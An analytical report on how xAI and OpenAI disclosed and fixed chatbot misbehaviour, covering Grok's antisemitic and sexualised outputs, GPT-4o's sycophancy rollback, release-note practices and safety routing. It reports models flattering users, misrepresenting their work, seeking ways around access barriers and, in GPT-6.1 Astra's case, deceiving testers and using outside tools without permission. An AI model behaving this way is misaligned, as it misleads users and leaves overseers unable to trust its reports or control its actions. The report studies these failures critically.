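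The model itself may also have been a cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, found it "very credulous" to blame a change of prompt at all. He argued that a tweak of this kind can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour, xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn first from unfiltered internet text and don't "precisely understand" their prompts, so an instruction can bring out material its writer never had in mind.

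Two events before 8 July support Bicking. The remarks about Jewish executives came before both the public line and the upstream change, as xAI dates it, and Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll in May. Grok evidently didn't need the 7 July instructions to produce antisemitic material. But training doesn't explain why the outbreak started when it did, unless xAI also replaced the model that weekend, which Musk's talk of retraining might suggest but the repository couldn't have shown.

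These causes most likely combined. xAI had a model with weak resistance to this material, had just told it to be less deferential, and then accidentally told it to copy the mood of whoever it was talking to. Only the instruction to be less deferential was public. It was probably the least important cause, but it got most of the early blame because people could read it. Even after xAI's apology, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* described the faulty prompt as telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, which is the wording of the public line. Incomplete publication can therefore make a diagnosis worse by drawing attention to one cause before the others are known.

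xAI doesn't seem to have thought the wording dangerous in itself. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that Grok 4's prompt on GitHub, a week after the scandal, told that model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported of the same update that xAI seemed to have removed the permission. The two may have read different files, since xAI kept separate prompts for the bot and the chat assistant, or the same file at different times. If MediaPost is right, xAI either trusted its ablations, which had cleared the line, or was taking a considerable risk with a newer model.

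### A fix that readers could follow

The repository was much more useful in the case of two embarrassing Grok 4 failures. When people asked the model for its opinion on a controversial subject such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for posts by Elon Musk before answering. When they asked for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler".

xAI explained both on 15 July. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the jokes about MechaHitler. The previous week's scandal had become source material for the next model. On questions of opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, but that it was made by xAI, and so it went to find out what xAI or Musk thought.

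xAI published its fixes in the repository, and Willison (2025) quotes them. One new line requires Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another says that, for questions about its own identity or preferences, Grok can't trust what third parties write on the web and X, and should avoid searching there. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably because users had got round it by asking.

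The second line was in a separate file whose name suggests text that xAI adds at each turn of a conversation. xAI was more open about at least this part of Grok's instructions than Anthropic, which publishes only the names of its reminders.

Readers could also see that the repair was provisional. Two days earlier, xAI had added a comment for developers to the published prompt, explaining the edit more plainly than Anthropic usually explains its own. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI wrote that taking opinions from Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

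This was the easiest kind of case for a published prompt, because users could already watch Grok 4 run the searches and xAI wanted people to know that it had responded. The commits still let anyone confirm that xAI had done what it said, and they showed developers who build on Grok exactly what had changed. But the behavior came from the model, so nobody could have predicted it by reading the prompt beforehand, and the repository couldn't show whether xAI ever finished the deeper fix.

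It was less clear how much of Grok the published prompts covered. On 12 July Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version for subscribers paying $300 a month, refused to reveal its system prompt, unlike the ordinary Grok 4. He then added that the website might instead have failed to display text containing certain markup, or that the model might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching for it. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing an official copy of Heavy's prompt would have been the simplest way to settle the matter.

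### From regular updates to silence

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, noted in the July 2025 edition of its ratings that xAI had promised to update the repository regularly. Its November edition said that xAI "regularly releases" the full text of its prompts, and that Anthropic and xAI were the only rated companies with any transparency about theirs. Neither edition mentions that the instructions xAI blamed in July had never been in the repository, though the first may have been finished too early to include this. Both misdate the February 2025 incident by a year. The institute seems to have checked whether xAI was publishing prompts but not whether they matched the ones Grok was using.

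Soon afterwards, xAI even stopped updating the repository where it had promised the public could comment on every change. On 31 May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last commit as six months old, which dates it to around the end of November 2025. The page's written summary still called the repository "actively updated", but its own figures contradicted this, and it rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive". People were still interested in the project. They had opened three issues (public comments or complaints) in the previous 30 days, and 4,135 users had bookmarked it, up from about 3,600 the previous October.

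xAI probably changed Grok's prompt during the gap without publishing the changes, since it had rewritten the prompt several times in a single week of July 2025. By April 2026, Willison evidently no longer counted xAI as a publisher, because he wrote that Anthropic was "the only major AI lab" to publish the prompts of its chat products. He is unlikely to have forgotten xAI's repository, which he knew well and had criticised for its upkeep. His claim was literally false, since old Grok prompts were still online, but a prompt from November is of little use for understanding a chatbot in April.

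xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and further versions in August and September. SourcePulse's figures stop before then, so they leave open whether xAI went back to publishing with the new models. If it did, readers still lack a dated record of any edits it made in the first half of the year.

Grok caused its worst harm in those months. From late December 2025, users on X got it to undress women in photographs and to produce sexualised images of children. One researcher who analysed the bot's account for 24 hours estimated that it was producing more than 6,000 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. In January 2026, Belanger reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* that Grok's published safety instructions forbade helping anyone who "clearly" meant to create or share child sexual abuse material, and gave this rule the highest priority. But they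 also told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to make "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage.

There is a harmless reason to write this. Eighteen-year-olds are teenagers, people often call grown women girls, and a chatbot that refuses every request containing either word will annoy many innocent users. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for chatbots, still thought the rule unworkable. He argued that a user who hides their purpose doesn't show "clear intent", and that an innocent request, such as one for a girl model taking swimming lessons, can still produce a harmful picture if the model's training links ordinary phrases to young or scantily dressed people. He would have had xAI check the finished images as well as the requests. Georges has a product to sell and said he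 was guessing at how xAI's safeguards worked, but his argument doesn't depend on those details.

Belanger noted that xAI had last updated the safety instructions two months earlier. The passage about good intent had thus been public since about November, weeks before the flood of images began. It could have served as a warning if someone with Georges's experience had read it and xAI had listened. Instead it served as evidence, because critics could quote xAI's own rules as governments in Europe, India and Malaysia began inquiries.

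It is less certain that the passage caused the images. The rules were written for a chatbot, and xAI may control its image generator mainly by other means, such as filters, that it doesn't publish. If the last commit came around the end of November, xAI published no change to its prompts in response to the images, in January or in the four months after. People who relied on the repository couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the live instructions without publishing them, fixed the problem elsewhere, or left the instructions as they were.

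In July 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, again responded to a scandal by publishing material. Users discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, could upload everything in the folder where they ran it. One reported that it had sent passwords, private documents and photos to xAI's servers. xAI switched the uploads off and, within about a day of the outcry, released some 844,530 lines of the tool's source code. Willison presumed that xAI wanted to regain users' trust. The code is a much fuller disclosure than a prompt because it includes the program that assembles what the model reads, which is the layer that failed in July 2025. Readers could see that remnants of the upload function were still there but disabled, as The Decoder reported. As in May 2025, users had found the problem before xAI published anything that could have revealed it.

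### The promises about review and monitoring

xAI's other two promises from May 2025 concern its internal work, so outsiders can judge them only by results. July was an early test of both.

xAI promised the review to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own. By xAI's account, the change of 7 July was an edit to code, which a review of prompt edits might not have covered. But it had the same effect as an edit to the prompt, and a review that ignores the code can't guarantee what instructions the model gets. The line about politically incorrect claims was an edit to the prompt itself, made in public two months after the promise. Either xAI reviewed and approved it, or the review wasn't working. Approval seems likelier, given what Musk had been asking for in public. Review protects against employees who act alone, as xAI said had happened in February and May, but not against a decision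 that the company's owner wants.

The monitoring team was supposed to work day and night. The faulty code went live at about 11 pm in California on 7 July, and according to xAI, it "observed undesired responses" the next morning. The bot stayed online until mid-afternoon. Most of the worst posts may have appeared during the day, in which case a night shift would have had little to see. But several hours passed between xAI's first observation and the shutdown, and anyone on the platform could read the bot's replies as they appeared.

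Six months later the response was slower. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety team made its first official statement about the sexualised images after nearly a week of protest. The team blamed the users who had asked for the images, and it announced no changes to Grok. A monitoring team may have reported the problem on the first day and been overruled, but that would not have helped the people in the pictures.

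Former employees have since said that xAI came to care less about safety. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises their complaint that the company had weakened its safeguards, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. The summary is machine-written and second-hand, and it doesn't mention the monitoring team or the review of prompts, so it is weak evidence about either promise. It does suggest that these former employees didn't think the problem was a lack of procedures.

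## Has OpenAI announced its model updates since the sycophancy rollback?

OpenAI blamed its flattering GPT-4o update on training, so unlike xAI, it kept its system prompt private and promised to tell users when it changed its models.

### Six days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, although some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The 25 April entry on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* help page lists better memory and better problem-solving in science and maths. It also mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds", which OpenAI thought made GPT-4o "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

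Users thought the update made GPT-4o too flattering. Its effusive praise soon became a joke on social media, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers would follow.

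Fortune reported that Altman had already admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He referred to more than one update, but OpenAI discusses only one in its own accounts. The previous entry for GPT-4o in the release notes is from 27 March, when OpenAI called the model more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". If Altman also meant that update, the rollback restored a version that he found too flattering.

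### How several improvements added up to flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within a day or so of the rollback. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It listed several remedies, including better training, more user testing before a release and a choice of default personalities, but none involved telling users about the next change. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

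The post of 2 May was much more detailed, and Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem, the account engineers write after a service goes down. In it, OpenAI explained that it often tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

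One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also reward agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose training scores two answers to the person who wants to put their savings into a friend's café. The primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 5.8. At 60% it still wins, 6.8 to 6.6, but at 50% it loses 6.5 to 7. So a developer could test several changes one at a time, find that each leaves the candid answer ahead, and still get a model that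 flatters after combining them.

The weights and scores are not public, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered, a test xAI later said it had run on Grok's instructions. OpenAI was also unsure about the effect of memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases but not in general.

The two posts also leave unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected these ratings for years, had apparently never trained on them before. But in its first post, OpenAI described them as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other form, and the April update made them a separate reward signal.

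A published prompt would have revealed none of this. The prompt may not have changed on the Thursday and Friday, when the model got worse. A reader comparing versions would first have noticed a change after Sunday night, when OpenAI added a patch to fix the problem. The patch would at least have confirmed that OpenAI took the complaints seriously, but users had already noticed the flattery on their own.

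### What OpenAI promised

In its 2 May post, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to "proactively communicate" about future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include "an explanation of known limitations" when announcing incremental updates, as it did for major launches.

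The promise didn't require OpenAI to announce changes before making them, publish measurements or put every announcement in the same place. Near the end of the post, OpenAI gave a weaker version, saying it would "try to communicate" even subtle changes if they could "meaningfully change" how people interact with ChatGPT. OpenAI had just misjudged one change, and under this version it would still decide which changes are meaningful.

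It was still a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. Digital Trends (2024) reported that OpenAI had put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT in August 2024 and announced it the following week without specifying what had changed. The entry in OpenAI's model notes begins with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI explained there that measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was itself a subject of research. That is a fair point, and the April update later illustrated the difficulty. In an entry from November 2024, OpenAI gave even less detail, stating only that it had updated GPT-4o mini and which users would get it.

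### Six entries

The table scores six announcements OpenAI has made since the promise. The columns on advance notice and measurements apply a higher standard than OpenAI promised, because outsiders need advance notice to object to a change and measurements to check a claim about it. "Same day" means that OpenAI dated the announcement the day the change began.

| Announcement | Advance notice | Description of the new behaviour | Known limitations | Measurements |
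|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2025, more natural speech in Advanced Voice | Same day | Specific | Yes, two | None |
| 3 October 2025, GPT-5 Instant's replies to people in distress | Same day | Specific | None | Published 24 days later |
| 22 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant's personality | Same day | General | None | None |
| 4 February 2026, GPT-5.2's thinking time | 25 days late for the first change | Specific, but without amounts | Admits a mistake | None |
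| 6 August 2026, GPT-5.6 in everyday chats | Same day for subscribers, up to a few days for free users | Specific, with a sample conversation | None in the post, which links to a system card | Two error reductions |
| 29 October 2026, less flattery from GPT-6 | Same day | One sentence | None | None |

OpenAI best kept its promise about limitations in the first of these entries, published five weeks after it made the promise. It warned subscribers that the new voice might occasionally vary in tone and pitch, and that in rare cases it still produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A user who heard what sounded like an advert mid-conversation could look this up and learn that it was a known fault. OpenAI has been much less frank in its later entries on how its models write.

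OpenAI's announcements of its 2026 personality updates are brief and almost entirely positive. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational". On 10 February it made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". The February entry doesn't mention the January update, so the second change could be a correction of the first or an unrelated adjustment. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better". OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing such a subtle update, which it hadn't done properly in April 2025.

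Some entries mention faults, but only faults that OpenAI is fixing. On 3 March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer needless caveats and dead ends. On 16 March it announced that the same model would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The second entry is concrete enough that anyone could check it by reading a few dozen answers. But OpenAI had promised to explain limitations when it released an update, and users learned of this one on the day the fix began to take effect.

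When GPT-6 began to reach ChatGPT's free users on 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the model could mix text with diagrams and calculators and could start answering before it had finished reasoning. Three weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to "reduce overly flattering language", according to the entry preserved in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements. The update was for free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

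About a year and a half after the rollback, OpenAI again had a model in wide use that it considered too flattering. It handled this announcement better than the one in April 2025, because it named the problem plainly and said who would get the fix. It did not say how flattering the model had been, how much the update helped or whether it had known about the problem at launch. OpenAI ought to have figures, because it said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

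### Notice and numbers

OpenAI gives advance notice when it withdraws a model. It told o3 users on 28 May 2026 that they would lose access on 26 August, and it told GPT-4o users two weeks ahead. This gives people time to plan, save their work or complain before the model is withdrawn. But when OpenAI changes how a model behaves, it usually publishes the release note on the day the change starts.

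Retirements are easier to announce in advance than updates, because OpenAI can set a retirement date early but may still be adjusting an update shortly before release. It also can't always tell which updates people will mind. But announcing a new personality a few days ahead would take OpenAI little effort, and would give people who rely on ChatGPT for advice time to save some old answers for comparison.

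OpenAI announces updates more often than it publishes measurements of their effects. When it updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, it claimed only that the model now handled signs of distress as well as its slower reasoning model. OpenAI published figures on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), reporting that responses falling short of its desired behaviour had become 65–80% less common. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. This is a substantial disclosure for an update to an existing model, but OpenAI set the standard for a good response itself, and people had already been using the new version for over three weeks.

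OpenAI published test results with the update in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for subscribers, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model for free users. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had independently verified these figures.

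The figures are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 68% reduction could mean a fall from 50 faulty answers in a hundred to 16, or from 5 to fewer than 2, and the difference matters to someone with a medical question. The comparison is with GPT-5.5 Instant, not GPT-5.6 Sol, which subscribers had been able to use since July, so the figures don't show how the August update changed Sol. They also don't cover tone. OpenAI claimed that the new version "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", which is the opposite of sycophancy, but it published no measurement of this.

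The update also left OpenAI with two models named GPT-5.6 Sol. The version tuned for conversation went only into ordinary chats, while ChatGPT's tools for office work and programming kept the earlier one. OpenAI disclosed this clearly, but two colleagues in August, one using chat and the other a programming tool, might still have been surprised that "GPT-5.6 Sol" behaved differently for each of them.

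### Finding the announcements

OpenAI announces updates in several places, and its lists don't match. A copy of the model notes from August 2026 omits the updates of 24 June and 6 August, which are both in the separate ChatGPT release notes. The June update changed how GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI called its most-used model, gives advice and handles disagreement. The flattery update of 29 October, however, is in Releasebot's copy of the model notes but missing from a copy of the ChatGPT notes that includes entries for the 29th and 30th.

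To learn of every change, a person would have to follow both pages and read each entry to the end. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in a single entry that ChatGPT now stays closer to the documents people attach and that it had changed how pasted text looks. OpenAI also has a third list, *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino version of a page covering all its products. In November 2026, its newest items were a payment wallet and a way for administrators to change users' email addresses.

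An entry's date may not be the day OpenAI posted it. Releasebot records when it first detected each entry. It detected the flattery entry on 29 October, the date OpenAI gave it. Another entry with the same date, about a revision of OpenAI's published rules for its models, was not detected until 6 November. Releasebot had picked up a different new entry on 2 November, so OpenAI probably added the entry about the rules some days late, unless Releasebot overlooked it. The delay may have mattered little, because OpenAI had also published a blog post on the revision. Still, "same day" in the table relies mostly on OpenAI's own dates.

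### Changes announced after the fact

Outsiders can judge OpenAI's announcements, but they can't count the updates it never announced. The best evidence about unannounced updates comes from changes OpenAI disclosed late.

On 6 June 2025, a month after promising to announce its updates, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, released less than a week earlier. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI's automated monitoring found an increase in "content flags". The model notes contain no entry for the release itself, so anyone relying on them would have learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI did not specify there what kind of content had been flagged. The quick rollback suggests that its monitoring had improved since April, or at least that this fault was easier for software to detect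 than flattery.

The second concerned thinking time, OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended setting by mistake. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended on 4 February, after users who had chosen it for more careful answers had received less thinking time for 25 days. It published an entry covering all these changes only after restoring Extended.

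OpenAI couldn't have announced its mistake before noticing it, but it could have announced the deliberate cuts. Anthropic announced a similar reduction in Claude Code's effort inside the product that March, and backed down after users objected. OpenAI gave its users no such notice. It might reply that a setting isn't a model update, and on a strict reading the promise covers only models. Under the weaker version of the promise, a cut in how long the model thinks surely counts as a subtle change that people would notice. OpenAI wrote in the same entry that it adjusts these settings periodically based on ongoing experiments, but it didn't commit to announcing each adjustment.

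A more general gap is that OpenAI didn't mention tests when it promised to announce updates. Before a release, it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares how they respond. The flattering GPT-4o went through such a test, so some people were talking to it before the official rollout on 24 April. Announcing every test might spoil the results, since people who expect a change tend to see one. But a user who finds that ChatGPT has suddenly become strange may be in a test.

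### The routing dispute of September 2025

The most heated dispute came in September 2025, when paying users who had chosen a particular model, often GPT-4o, discovered that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a different one. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that the switch happened when a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive, and that the subscribers considered the substitute inferior.

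In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had begun testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might send a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to take extra care with them. The system routed each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

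Turley wrote that OpenAI had mentioned the routing before, but it had not announced the full scope, which users discovered for themselves. According to The Decoder, a blog post earlier that month had presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", while Turley's statement extended it to any conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject. That covers many more people, including someone writing about a dead pet or a difficult brother, who would have had no reason to think the blog post applied to them.

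Users also disagreed with OpenAI about how visible the switch was. A person would ask which model was active only if they already suspected a change. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user who described an emotional bond with GPT-4o complained that the screen still showed "GPT-4o" after the system had changed to GPT-5. Another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes OpenAI as saying that users will "sometimes" see a note reading "Used GPT-5" under a reply. OpenAI may have added the note because of the complaints, or may have shown it only in some cases.

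There was a serious argument for the routing. A participant in the second thread wrote that GPT-4o had led many people to dangerous places, and that some had used its storytelling to encourage delusions. In April, OpenAI had been unable to keep GPT-4o from flattering people, and someone in a crisis may struggle to pick the safest model from a menu. This is a much better reason for switching models than for leaving the label unchanged. OpenAI may have feared that a notice would make a distressed person feel judged, but if it later showed one, it evidently didn't think so for long.

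The model release notes have three entries for September 2025, two about a programming model and one about OpenAI's rules for its models. None mentions the test that routed sensitive parts of conversations to a slower reasoning model. The notes first mention routing on 3 October, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Instant had become better at recognising distress and would now receive those parts of conversations instead.

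OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the dispute for that model, but automatic switching continues. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users to a reasoning model. In its entry on the change, it added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but didn't say which topics trigger a switch.

### The prompt OpenAI doesn't publish

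OpenAI still does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt and has announced no plan to do so in its release notes up to late November 2026. It does sometimes announce changes to the prompt. On 12 May 2025, ten days after its promise, it reported editing GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image generator when someone wanted a picture. The personality update of 22 January 2026 was also a prompt change, according to its title.

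In the January entry, OpenAI said that the model would be better at "adapting its tone contextually", which could describe many different edits. If OpenAI had published the old and new instructions, readers could have seen whether it had told the model to use more slang, match the user's mood or be more encouraging. The last two would have interested readers who remembered the sycophancy rollback of April 2025, or Grok's failure when xAI's code included an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

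OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, a long document describing how it wants its models to behave. It announces revisions to the Spec in its model notes, often in more detail than it gives to the models themselves. The Spec is useful for showing that a chatbot has broken its maker's rules, but outsiders can't use it to predict what the chatbot will do. For example, Fortune noted during the GPT-4o incident that the Spec already included a rule against sycophancy.

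The Spec may also be getting less useful for judging a chatbot's manner. On 29 October 2026, the same day as the update against flattery, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

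## Have behaviour problems blocked a launch at OpenAI?

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases so that bad behaviour could stop one. The clearest case since then is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 because the model had become less honest about its own work and more inclined to go beyond its instructions.

### The review that the flattering GPT-4o passed

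In 2025 OpenAI checked each new version of a ChatGPT model in several ways. *Offline evaluations* tested the model on set tasks in areas such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also talked to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to find faults that automated tests miss. Safety evaluations could stop a release. If the results were good, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, a small trial on live users, and looked at their ratings and usage.

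The safety evaluations that could stop a release mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model. But a model can also harm a well-meaning user, for example by agreeing that they should put their savings into a friend's café. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but it used those tests more to track progress than to decide on releases.

The April update did well in the offline evaluations, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it, but no test in the review measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the review. OpenAI also did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for flattery. Some of them were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some said the model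 felt slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later it called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was an especially poor guide because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used ratings of the same kind to judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that test.

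Rushed testing may have played a part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials at US agencies, cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. More time would have helped only if testers had used it to check for flattery.

The brief also cites a post on X in which Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update's first system prompt had unintended side effects. In its own account, OpenAI blames training and doesn't mention these side effects. If McLaughlin was right, the system prompt was part of the problem from the start, and publishing it might have given outsiders a clue after all.

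### The new rule

OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as those involving hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the unease of a few expert testers could have been enough to hold back the April update.

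The rule still leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion because it doesn't specify how bad a problem has to be, how many testers have to object or who decides. Every model hallucinates sometimes, so OpenAI can't block every model that does. The table lists this promise and the others that support it, with the evidence an outsider would need to check each one.

| Promise | What an outsider would need to see |
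|---|---|
| Explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch | Who approved it, on what evidence, and which results would have led to a refusal |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Sample questions, the scoring method, and scores for the old and new versions, including for small updates |
| In some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version | A public invitation, and a summary of what the volunteers reported and what OpenAI changed |
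| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Their main objections and what OpenAI did about them |
| Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests | Proof that the new tests would have failed the April version of GPT-4o |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Scores for individual rules, such as the one against sycophancy |

OpenAI could publish most of this without giving away how it trains its models. But in July 2025, Georgetown Law found only high-level summaries of the fixes and no arrangement for independent verification. OpenAI had also not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases. In its brief, Georgetown Law asked how the April update had scored and what score it had needed. It also linked to two public sets of test questions on sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic, which would let outsiders compare OpenAI's models with others.

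A good sycophancy test is hard to design because some praise is deserved. A chatbot can tell our investor that the café has a good location and still warn against putting all their savings into it. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users just after the rollback that the company was building more detailed measures of sycophancy. According to VentureBeat (2025), she said that not all compliments are equal and that future models would have to distinguish support from uncritical agreement.

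### What the system cards show

OpenAI published sycophancy results in its system card for GPT-5 in August 2025, within about three months of its promise. It scored the models' replies to a fixed set of messages, with a lower score meaning less sycophancy. The main chat version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI did not publish a cutoff score above which it would have stopped the launch.

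Later system cards suggest that OpenAI does have minimum standards. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says it checked by hand the model's apparent failures on a test with images related to self-harm. It found that the automated grader had marked some good answers as bad, and concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements". The card doesn't explain what those requirements were, so readers can't use it to check whether the model met them.

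By September 2026, sycophancy had become harder to find in OpenAI's system cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for it in the chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, though they do cover other behaviours that the 2025 rule names. For example, on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

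The card's closest equivalent to a sycophancy test is its test for emotional reliance. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, the test can catch problems that only emerge over many turns. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test would still miss some flattery, since a chatbot can praise the café plan in a single reply without making the user emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

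On 7 October, the day before GPT-6 began to reach free ChatGPT users, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report with sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception. Three weeks later it updated the model in ChatGPT to make it less flattering. OpenAI may have missed the flattery in its review, as in April 2025, or noticed it and thought it too mild to justify a delay. Delaying the launch over mild flattery would arguably have been excessive, but outsiders can't tell whether the flattery was mild.

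OpenAI now seems to document its smaller updates better than it did in May 2025, when only big launches got system cards. Its *Deployment safety* page, which collects its system cards, lists an addendum for GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, the same day as the flattery update.

The cards mostly compare a new model with the one before it. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran into a barrier during office work, such as an error message denying it access. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, which OpenAI counts as a failure, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Releasing the newer model was reasonable on these figures, especially since the test was deliberately run without the usual safeguards and mostly involved low stakes. But the figures also show that the rule allows OpenAI to release a model that fails such a test about one time in five.

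### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests and had not been honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done. It had also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

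Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

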